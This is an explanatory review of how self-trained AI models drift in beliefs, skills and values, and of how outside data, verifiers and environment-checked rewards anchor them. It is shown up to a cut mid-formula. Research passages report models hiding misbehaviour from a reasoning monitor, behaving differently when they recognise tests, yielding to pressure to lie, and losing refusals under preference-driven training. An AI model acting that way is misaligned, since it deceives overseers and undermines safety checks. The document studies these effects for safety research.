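# Real-world grounding and value drift in self-trained AI systems

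## What drift is and what grounding could mean

Self-training is the practice of training an AI model on data or rewards that the model, or an earlier version of it, produced. Developers want it because human examples and judgements are expensive and only as good as the people who supply them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version in which a language model scored its own answers and was trained on the scores for three rounds. Both its answers and its scoring improved. The danger is that a mistake in one round becomes training material for the next. One proposed remedy is grounding, which ties training to something outside the model's output, such as sensor readings or the results of its actions.

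Two experiments show what is at stake. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model solve grade-school arithmetic problems and then judge its own solutions without an answer key. Training pushed the model towards the solutions it had accepted. Zhou also compared every answer with the key but kept that comparison out of the training. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct ones stayed at about 20%. (Zhou held accuracy low on purpose, by suppressing written reasoning, because a model that is nearly always right has few errors to overrate.)

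The other learner was a robot arm. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) started with a controller that pulled a drawer out in 10% of its attempts. A person watched each further attempt and scored it 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the controller trained on those scores. It then succeeded in 90% of 20 trials.

Both systems learned from their own attempts, but the arm's score depended on a drawer, while the language model's score came from the model itself. The tasks also differ, so the pair is only an illustration. Zhou's control is a closer comparison. It used the same data and algorithm but took the reward from the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the inflated self-approval did not appear.

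### The vocabulary of training

A *policy* is the part of a system that chooses actions, formally a mapping from states to actions. For a robot arm, the state is what its sensors register and the action is a movement; for a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or fragment. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. A *reward* is a number attached to an action or a whole rollout, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy to make high rewards more likely. Lee and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as V = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], the expected sum of the rewards rₜ over all steps t, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's intentions enter this formula only through r, so nothing in the formula would correct r if it rewarded the wrong thing.

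Most chat models also go through stages that involve people more directly. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In *human-feedback training*, people choose the better of two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before this stage. KL measures how far the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty already limits drift, but it usually does so by keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself,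 not to anything outside it.

A *verifier* is any check that accepts, rejects or scores an output. Examples include a program run, a proof checker, a person checking a drawer and a model grading its own output.

### Beliefs, skills and values

A self-trained model can drift in its beliefs, its skills or its values, and these do not have to move together.

A language model's beliefs here are only the answers it treats as true and its confidence in them. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) put a small model through five rounds of answering 3,000 trivia questions and then training on its own answers. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But its confidence rose, and its accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident in fell from 87% to 80%.

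Self-training does not have to cause this sharpening. If a model with output probabilities p trains on faithful samples from p, the average gradient is Σ p(y) ∇log p(y), which equals ∇Σ p(y). Probabilities always sum to 1, so this gradient is zero. In the experiment, the sharpening came from two ordinary shortcuts, training on each answer twice and cutting off unlikely words when sampling. Sumit and colleagues removed both in a single run, and the variety of generated answers stayed flat, although the model's multiple-choice confidence then drifted the other way, into underconfidence. More damaging loops end in model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow repeated training on generated data.

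A model's skills, meaning what it can do, can disappear faster than its beliefs shift. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model training on competitive programming problems. The share it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200, although the dataset and objective stayed the same.

*Value drift* is an unintended change, over training or use, in what a system pursues, refuses or gives weight to, measured through its behaviour. Bhatia and colleagues separate beliefs about facts, such as the current immigration rate, from values, which a model expresses when it judges whether a country should stop immigration. They asked models 550 value questions on 11 topics at many points during training, and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Fine-tuning one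 small model on a collection of real chatbot conversations raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the shift was essentially complete within the first tenth of the training. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no degradation in the fine-tuned models, so a developer who relied only on those tests would have missed the shift.

### How researchers measure values

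Drift in a model's opinions on immigration is a mild case. Safety researchers care more about whether a model refuses harmful requests, stays honest and avoids risky actions, and each has its own kind of test.

Refusal is the simplest disposition to measure. Researchers send a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds questions about whether a model declines resources its task does not need, and whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator.

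Honesty takes more care to measure, because a mistaken model can still be honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It elicits what a model believes, pressures it to say something else, and compares the answers. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that about 83% of models gave way to pressure in a test of this design.

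Researchers use dilemmas to test whether a model takes risky actions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) distinguishes the values a model states in a survey, expresses in conversation and reveals through its choices, and infers values from the choices. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same 10,399 dilemmas and explains the scoring. Each dilemma offers two actions, with labels recording which of 16 values, such as privacy or care, each action favours and whether it involves a risk such as deception or power-seeking. Each choice counts as a win for the values the chosen action favours, and an Elo rating, the method used to rank chess players, ranks the values by these wins. A second score measures how often the model chose a risky action in dilemmas that offered at least one.

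Asking a model directly is a poor substitute for any of this. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models endorsed on a questionnaire with those they showed in realistic dilemmas, and found only a weak match. Human participants had a similar gap. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24).

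Behavioural tests also miss problems. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. In the default setting, where the model reasoned step by step before answering, it would have passed a safety test because it declined resources it didn't need about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With the reasoning switched off, it declined them 30 percentage points less often.

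Tests can also be too imprecise to detect small changes. Kaplan holds that a test, like a laboratory scale, must give repeatable results before anyone trusts it. The 35 harmful requests in the study could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 percentage points. Refusals fell from 87% to 79% after training on good medical advice, but 35 requests are too few to show whether the fall was real. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Kaplan found no sign that this had shaped the results, but could not rule it out.

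### Three meanings of grounding

In AI training, "grounding" can mean training a system on sensor data, letting it learn from the results of its actions, or basing its reward on those results. A system can be grounded in any one of these ways without the others.

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, was trained on sensor data alone. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by masking parts of each clip and having the model predict a learned summary of what was missing. Cameras recorded the footage, so the physical world shaped it, but the model took no actions and received no reward. A second stage added less than 62 hours of robot recordings, again without reward. The resulting system could plan movements for robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of those recordings.

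Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, grounded their agents in the consequences of their actions, as a step towards the proposed goal of AI that learns mainly from experience. In their example, an agent learns to book flights on the web. At each point in an expert's demonstration, the agent tries several other actions, and the training data record what follows, such as the error message after an invalid date. The agent then learns to predict these outcomes, which it observes only as text and which nobody scores.

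A record of what happened does not show which outcomes are better. Both of these systems got that information from another source: V-JEPA 2 was given an image of the desired result as its goal, and the flight-booking agent later imitated the expert. In the drawer experiment, the reward provided it. That reward is *environment feedback*, a training signal computed from what happened after the system acted. A system can also receive this feedback without a record of what happened. For example, a model that writes programs may receive only a number showing whether they passed a test, with no description of what went wrong.

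Grounding can also come from an independent check on correctness rather than from a share of the training data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the example of programs that learn a game by playing against themselves. They generate nearly all their own games, but the rules determine who won. By the paper's account, a loop is closed when its targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one family of models and no independent signal of correctness enters.

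Philosophers also use "grounding" for another problem, which is how a symbol or an internal state comes to be about anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that links to sensory representations are not enough by themselves, because they connect representations only with other representations. Researchers can study drift, which is a question about training, without solving this problem.

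### What makes a signal an anchor

An *anchor* is an outside signal that pulls a system back towards a fixed target whenever the system departs from it. A signal can anchor a particular thing only if it responds to changes in that thing, does not share the model's errors, and corrects errors at least as fast as they accumulate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) credits David Armstrong, in 1973, with comparing a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. It also describes Robert Nozick's "sensitivity" condition on knowledge, which requires that the person would not have believed the proposition if it had been false. This has the same form as the demand for dependence. A working thermometer meets the equivalent condition because it would have given a lower reading in a colder room, while one stuck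 at 20 degrees fails it even if the room happens to be at 20 degrees.

Now suppose the occupant resets the thermometer every morning to match his own guess. It still responds to the room during the day, but its readings now include his error and cannot correct it. AI judges often share errors with the models they grade, so they cannot correct those errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent judges would have been on fewer than one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that when the reward comes from the model in training, errors that an independent source would have exposed become systematic.

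A judge can be independent without being a different model, though. A panel of three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers from Zhou's self-trained model. A judge that was only told to recompute accepted 72% of wrong answers, but the same judge accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own solution before using the proposed one.

Outside information must arrive fast enough to be useful. A yearly thermometer reading is no use in a room that cools within an hour. The data-rate theorems of control theory, summarised in *Control Capacity* (2017), make this requirement exact. To keep an unstable system steady, a controller must receive information faster than the system generates uncertainty. For a linear system, the critical rate is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues, which are the factors by which deviations grow at each step. If a deviation doubles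 every step, the controller needs more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step. Nobody has the corresponding figure for a training loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists the minimum rate of outside signal that sustains improvement as an open problem. Faithful self-training cannot replace that signal, because its average push on the model is zero wherever the model is, so it does not bring back a model that has drifted.

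An answer key can't do for honesty what a thermometer does for temperature, because it measures whether a statement is true, and honesty depends on whether the model believes it. A sincere mistake and a lie can get the same score, and a lie that happens to be true passes. The MASK comparison comes closer because its score changes when a model's answer under pressure departs from its earlier one. But the earlier answer also comes from the model, so the comparison would miss drift that changed both answers in the same way.

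Another candidate is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The paper tests whether probes can still recover that belief while the model plays a character who denies the facts, and it reports failures. It leaves out questions the assistant gets wrong, so its results cover only cases where the model's belief is true.

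Even a good measurement may become unreliable when it is used as a training signal. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a second model, reading its written reasoning, caught it misbehaving. The first model kept misbehaving, but its reasoning came to look innocent, so the second model's judgments no longer depended on whether the first was misbehaving.

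## What outside data does for a model trained on its own output

The simplest outside signal is more data of the original kind, such as real photographs for a model that generates photographs or human writing for a model that generates text. Most of the theory about such data starts from model collapse, and a bell curve is enough to show how collapse works.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

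A bell curve has two parameters, its mean (the centre) and its variance (the average squared distance of values from the mean). Suppose real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A first model fits a curve to n real values and generates n new ones, a second model fits a curve to those, and so on. Each model uses maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the parameters that make the observed sample most probable. For a bell curve, these are the sample's own mean and the average squared distance from it.

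On average, this variance comes out slightly too small, because it is measured from the sample's mean, which lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does. With n values, the expected variance is exactly 1 − 1/n times the true variance. With 100 values, one generation loses an average of 1%, which is too little to notice. But the next model is fitted to samples from the narrower curve, so it loses another 1% of what remains. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

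Each refit also moves the mean by a small random amount, and nothing moves it back, so after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean. The final curve is therefore both too narrow and in the wrong place. The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, which is less than the average because a few runs keep much more. The usual statistical correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance, keeps the average at 100%, but the median still falls to about 36%.

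Suppose 10 of the 100 values in every generation are replaced with fresh real ones. If the current variance is v, the next one will on average be 0.99 × (0.9v + 0.1), ignoring the small effect of the drifting mean. The variance therefore settles at v = 0.099/0.109, or about 91% of the true variance, however long the loop runs. (With the drifting mean included, the figure is about 95%, because the real values and those from an off-centre model together cover a wider range.) A variance that had already shrunk to 37% of the true one would, on average, recover to 43% in a single generation. The real values pull the model back more strongly the further it has drifted.

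### Collapse in larger models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the problem to wide attention. When a model leaves out less common outputs, they are also missing from the data used to train the next model. Nearly all the language models the researchers trained this way came to repeat phrases, according to Scimex's news summary, *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*.

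The bell curve shows only one cause of collapse, which is that a finite sample misses rare events. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, list two more from the literature: a model may be too limited to represent the data exactly, and training favours patterns that are easy to learn. A larger sample removes neither cause.

In their own experiment, they repeatedly fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, with the previous generation's continuations making up 25%, 50% or 100% of the material. They then tested it on factual questions in five school and general-knowledge subjects. Accuracy fell while the answers stayed well formed, so a user could see fluent wrong answers before incoherent ones. Accuracy declined within a few generations when all the text was generated, and it still declined, though late, when only 25% was.

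Using 10% real values kept the bell curve stable, but using 75% real text did not preserve the model's knowledge. One likely reason is that most of the text had little to do with the test questions. When Keisha and colleagues repeated the loop with text selected for its relevance to world religions, one of the test subjects, accuracy on that subject fell about 15 times more slowly. They tried this with only one small model and one subject, but the result fits the requirement that an anchor must respond to the thing it is supposed to hold.

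### Keeping the old data

A developer can keep the original data when training a model on its own output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training loops in which generated data replaces real data with loops in which generated data is added to it. Models collapsed when the real data was replaced, but not when it was kept.

A short calculation for linear regression shows why. Suppose that every generation produces a batch of equal size, labeled by the current model with random noise added. If each batch replaces the earlier data, the new coefficient estimates are the old ones plus the full noise of the new batch, so the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the batches accumulate, the new batch is only 1/i of the pool at generation i, so it moves the estimates by only 1/i of its noise and adds only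 1/i² as much squared error. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first model, which learned from real data alone. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

In this calculation, accumulation makes the estimate move less with each generation but never moves it back towards the truth, so an error made in the second generation is permanent. This also explains the observation in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) that the final model performs worse than one trained purely on real data.

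In *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues compared three ways of using real and model-generated data. They tested each on multidimensional bell curves, another simple statistical model and language-model fine-tuning. Replacing the real data led to collapse in every case. Training on all the data accumulated so far kept the test error bounded, even though the share of real data shrank towards zero. Because that takes more computing with each generation, they also tried training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and performance declined slowly rather than collapsing. This last case is the closest to that of a developer with a fixed amount of computing power.

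The reassuring results also depend on assumptions about the model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation prevents collapse for maximum-likelihood models under standard technical conditions. They also constructed models that break some of those conditions and collapse arbitrarily fast, even with the original data still in the training set.

Generating more data in each generation also limits the drift. In the bell-curve example, the noise added at generation t is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the total stays finite if the sample grows somewhat faster than t. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives this rate for a broader class of estimators, and finds that a method with a consistent bias may need samples that grow faster than t². At that rate, the hundredth generation needs more than 10,000 times as much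 data as the first.

### One real data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) proved that a single real data point per generation can be enough to prevent model collapse in certain exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin.

Suppose a model of many yes-or-no values begins with 60% yes and receives no outside data. Each generation is as likely to drift up as down, so the expected share stays at 60%. But any single run keeps drifting until it reaches all yes or all no, after which nothing can change. Chance decides which, with a 60% probability of all yes and a 40% probability of all no.

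If each generation trains on m outside values as well as M generated ones, the long-run probability of finding the model at parameters θ is proportional to exp(−2m · KL(q ‖ θ)), where q is the source of the outside values and KL measures how far the model is from that source. This probability does not depend on M, even though one value among a million has almost no effect in ordinary statistics. The generated values do not move the model in any particular direction on average, and the random drift they cause shrinks as M grows at the same rate as the influence of the outside values, so the balance between the two stays the same.

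A model that avoids collapse can still have a variance well below the true value. For the bell curve, the formula implies that the variance averages 2m/(2m + 1) of the true value, where m is the number of real values per generation. Ten real values give about 95%, which matches the earlier calculation, but one gives only 67%. With one, the variance also fluctuates so much that it is below 46% of the true value half the time. Recovery from a disturbance is also slow, taking on the order of a million generations when each generation includes a million generated values.

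Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that whether outside data prevents collapse, and how well, depends on the model and the source. They say the result is only a hypothesis about large neural networks, because these have far more parameters than the classical theory assumes.

The result also requires faithful sampling. Developers often sample at low temperature, which favours a model's likelier outputs. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that under this kind of sampling one output eventually dominates, even if a limited amount of outside data enters at every step. Faithful sampling produces only random drift, which a weak pull can balance, but low-temperature sampling pushes the model in the same direction every time, and a single data point is too weak to counter that.

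Data from outside a model can also be the output of other models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed groups of models that each train on some real data and on one another's output. The group is stable if each model gives generated data a small enough weight, and how small depends on which models learn from which. Even in a stable group, the models become more alike. A developer who trains a model on new web text may therefore be giving it the tendencies of other models.

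### Checking instead of collecting

Fresh real data is expensive, and checking an output is often easier than producing a good one. Many developers therefore have a model generate data, discard whatever a verifier rejects, and train on the rest. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyzed the effects of this approach in linear regression. Their verifier has its own estimate of the true relationship and outputs only yes or no, accepting a generated value if it falls within some tolerance of what that estimate predicts.

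In a one-dimensional example, suppose the model's outputs centre on 0 and the verifier's estimate of the right value is 1. The verifier rejects more low outputs than high ones, so the average of the accepted outputs lies above 0, and the next model's outputs centre there. This continues until the outputs centre on 1, where the verifier rejects equally on both sides. Apart from random noise, each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed proportion. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same value. Yi and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation in which the verifier's estimate was off by one unit. Over 60 rounds, the model converged to the verifier's estimate rather than the true value.

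Early rounds can still bring large gains, because a model trained on little data has large random errors and even a slightly biased verifier removes many of them. An unbiased verifier leads the model to the truth. With a slightly biased one, the model improves at first, then stops improving or gets worse. A heavily biased verifier makes the model worse.

Yi and colleagues saw the early gains in an image generator that began with only 500 handwritten digits. Their verifier, trained on up to 60,000 real digits, scored each generated image for realism, and the generator retrained on the top tenth. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.6. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed. The generator improved because the verifier's choices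 gave it information from the 60,000 real images, so the method still required collecting real data even though the generator didn't retrain on it directly.

Even a perfect verifier has limits. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyzes a verifier that knows the true answer and accepts any output within a set margin of it. If the model's outputs vary widely compared with the margin, each round shrinks what remains of the initial error by a constant factor. If they vary little, the verifier mostly accepts cases that the model already gets right, so the model learns little. A tighter margin can increase the error when training updates only some of the model's parameters, because fewer examples pass the check.

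In *Grounded Scaling* (2026), Alibaba researchers Ding and Wang argue more broadly that a model trained on its own output still collapses when that output is verified. It ends up imitating its verifier, including the verifier's errors, instead of imitating itself as it would with unfiltered output. Ding and Wang see this as an advantage because developers can measure a verifier's errors against independent evidence.

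They also bound how much an inaccurate verifier can inflate the reward. If rewards lie between −C and C, and the KL divergence between the reported and true outcomes is at most ε, the verifier's reward can exceed the true reward by at most C√(2ε). With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the gap can reach 0.2, so even a small divergence allows a considerable error. The bound also takes ε as given, but ε may grow during training if the verifier is much less accurate on the unusual outputs that a model finds by optimising against it than on ordinary ones.

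Ding and Wang conclude that the best training environments are commercial ones, such as wholesale marketplaces and pharmaceutical supply chains, where outcomes like a cleared payment or a delivered parcel do not depend on the model's predictions. Their employer, Alibaba, runs marketplaces of this kind and would benefit if developers agreed. The paper proposes a direct comparison of verified commercial data, simulation and self-generated data, and specifies which results would count against its thesis, but it does not report having run the comparison. A cleared payment confirms that a sale took place, but not that the seller's agent described the goods honestly.

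### When people choose what a model learns from

The verifiers described so far check whether an output is right. Much of the generated material on the web was instead selected because somebody liked it. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when models train on such choices repeatedly. In the paper's setup, a person sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like output x. When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r(x) and rescales the total to 1. If one output's reward is 0.1 higher than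 another's, its odds relative to the other grow by about 10% per round and about 148-fold over 50 rounds. In the end, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward among those the first model could produce.

For large K, t rounds of choosing and retraining give the same result as human-feedback training with the penalty weight β set to 1/t, even though no one trains a reward model or runs reinforcement learning. Because β shrinks as t grows, the pull towards the reference model weakens with every round.

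Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a generator of small images in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of the human chooser. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator moved towards producing only aeroplanes over ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more unequal, even though the reward didn't single out any class.

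Real data limits this drift but does not remove it. When real images made up two thirds of the training data in the confidence experiment, the classes stayed roughly equal, but the average reward still rose before levelling off. In theory, too, the model stays within a bounded distance of the real data but no longer converges to it. With four outputs to choose from, the proof of that bound applies only if generated data makes up less than a quarter of the total.

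In the variance results, real data pulls the frequency of each kind of output towards its frequency in the data, whether the output is good or bad. It can restore rare cruelty as well as rare dialects. The selection result bears more directly on values, because selection moves the model towards outputs that a reward ranks as better. The confidence experiment suggests that selection will also change how often a model refuses harmful requests whenever the choosers' preferences are even slightly related to refusal.

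Outside data preserves a disposition only if the data displays it. A hypothetical case, calculated with the large-K formula, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model refuses 95% of a certain kind of harmful request, and the people choosing between its answers slightly prefer compliance, by 0.1 on the reward scale. After 50 rounds of training on chosen answers alone, the model refuses about 11%. If half of each round's data instead comes from a fixed collection in which 95% of such requests are refused, the refusal rate settles at about 94.5%. If that half comes from a collection in which none of these requests are refused, refusals disappear faster than they would with no outside data.

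All this assumes that the choosers' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that users' tastes shift after each round, part of the way towards what the model now produces, so their choices partly reflect its earlier output. Without real data, almost any output can take over if the model and its users both start close enough to it. With enough real data in every round, the loop reaches the same result from any starting point. The proof guarantees this only if generated data makes up less than a sixth of the training set, and far less if users have sharp preferences. Under those conditions, the choice of real data largely determines both what the model produces and what its users come to like.

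## Rewards a model gives itself compared with rewards the environment checks

The image generators that learned from users' favourite pictures shifted because their training data shifted. Reinforcement learning similarly shifts a model through explicit rewards, and how the model changes depends on what computes them. A model can grade itself, as the language model did with its own arithmetic. The environment can also provide rewards, such as by running a program, and the result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

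### Votes, confidence and checks

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem 32 times. Under a majority-vote reward, the training code finds the most common final answer and gives 1 to every attempt that reached it and 0 to the rest. Nobody has to supply the right answer. The method can work because a model's most common answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment). Confidence rewards use these probabilities instead of comparing final answers, and they are high when a few tokens have most of the probability. One version is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose, (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ) for an answer of T tokens. Another measures the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each step.

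To compute an environment-checked reward, the training code may run a program on test cases, compare a final answer with a stored one, or pass a proof to a proof checker. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) gives the example of an antiderivative, which can be hard to find but takes only some arithmetic at a few points to test. The paper also describes Absolute Zero, a system in which a model writes its own programming problems and the correct results come from running the code. A proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. Test cases are a weaker check because a program can pass them without solving the problem.

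### One question, two rewards

Both kinds of reward can enter the same objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL penalty for leaving the reference model. The policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Repeated choices by users had the same effect, with the number of rounds in place of 1/β.

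Suppose a model answers a question with one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and something else 10% of the time. Let the reward be 1 and β be 0.5, so that a rewarded answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With enough attempts, the majority vote picks the wrong answer. Its weight becomes 0.5 × 7.39 = 3.69, against 0.5 for the other answers, so its probability rises to 3.69/4.19, or about 88%. A correct check rewards the right answer instead. Its weight becomes 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96, against 0.6 for the other answers, so its probability rises to about 83%.

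| Answer | Before training | After majority vote | After a correct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common wrong answer | 50% | 88% | 14% |
| The right answer | 40% | 10% | 83% |
| Anything else | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The penalty is larger for the better outcome. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.39 after the correct check and 0.33 after the majority vote, because correcting the model's mistake changes the model more than reinforcing it does.

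In practice, each update moves the model only part of the way to this solution, and the next update uses a new vote. He et al. proved that if the winning answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. In the example, if the result of each round becomes the reference model for the next, the right answer has a probability of 0.2% after three rounds of majority voting, and only about 6% of batches of 32 attempts would contain it. If a developer introduced a correct check at that point, most batches would have no right answer to reward.

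A check does not have to be perfect. If it sometimes rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones, the formula uses each answer's average reward. The right answer overtakes the wrong one in a single round if the check accepts it at least 11 percentage points more often (half the logarithm of 0.5/0.4), and over many rounds if the check accepts it more often by any amount.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

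Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority-vote rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 17,400 competition problems. Its accuracy on three other sets of competition problems at first rose as fast as that of a model trained on the correct answers, and peaked at about twice its level before training. After 400 to 600 updates, its accuracy began to fall and the reward it gave itself jumped.

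The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy is optimal under the reward because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest case, a model that answers "0" to every maths problem.

The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, a value at which the formula puts nearly all the probability on the rewarded answer. Tuning helps only to a limited extent. When He and colleagues varied the penalty and three other settings across five self-rewards, nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

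Confidence rewards fail in more varied ways. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer favours short answers, because it multiplies one probability per token. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer scores 35% and a hundred-token answer scores 0.003%. In experiments by He and colleagues, answers shrank under this reward. They suggested averaging over tokens instead, but when they used rewards that did this, the model padded its answers with repeated text.

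*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards from running test cases with four confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens, for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. After 100 updates with test-case rewards, the model solved 15.4% of the problems on a separate coding benchmark. The best confidence reward reached 16.6% by update 30, but all four then levelled off or declined, and the worst had fallen to 9.3% by update 200. Even with this averaging, answers under the confidence rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, while the model trained on test cases still wrote about 5,300. Training with confidence rewards before switching to test cases brought no significant gain.

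How long a self-reward helps depends heavily on what the model already knows. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph problems. Rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote gave lasting gains only to mathematics-specialised Qwen models, and only on maths and science. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 updates. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

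Another experiment used an answer key in which some answers had been replaced with each model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the key corrupted, while Llama's performance suffered once 50% was corrupted. Llama learned the false answers almost as quickly as the true ones. Its reasoning often did not support its final answer even when that answer was right, which suggests it was memorising.

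### Why more problems can make it worse

In experiments by He and colleagues, more training data made majority voting work worse, although more data usually helps a model. They trained a small Qwen model for 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 maths problems. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the self-reward rose while the votes became less accurate. The formula for a single question cannot explain this, because it does not cover how training on one question affects another.

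Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it as a race. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's log-odds between them on problem i are zᵢ = uᵢ + λv, where uᵢ is specific to that problem, v is shared by all problems, and λ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain number or for short answers.

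At first, half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, so their pushes on v cancel. Then chance moves v slightly towards plus. Problems that lean towards plus now produce clearer majorities and push v harder, while the others push back less, so v moves further towards plus. With three attempts per vote, this feedback lasts only while the problems' probability of plus is between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, a shared push fades.

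With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the updates, so the problems take N times as long to settle. Meanwhile v receives a push from every problem and grows at a rate that does not depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives the shared bias more time to take over. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

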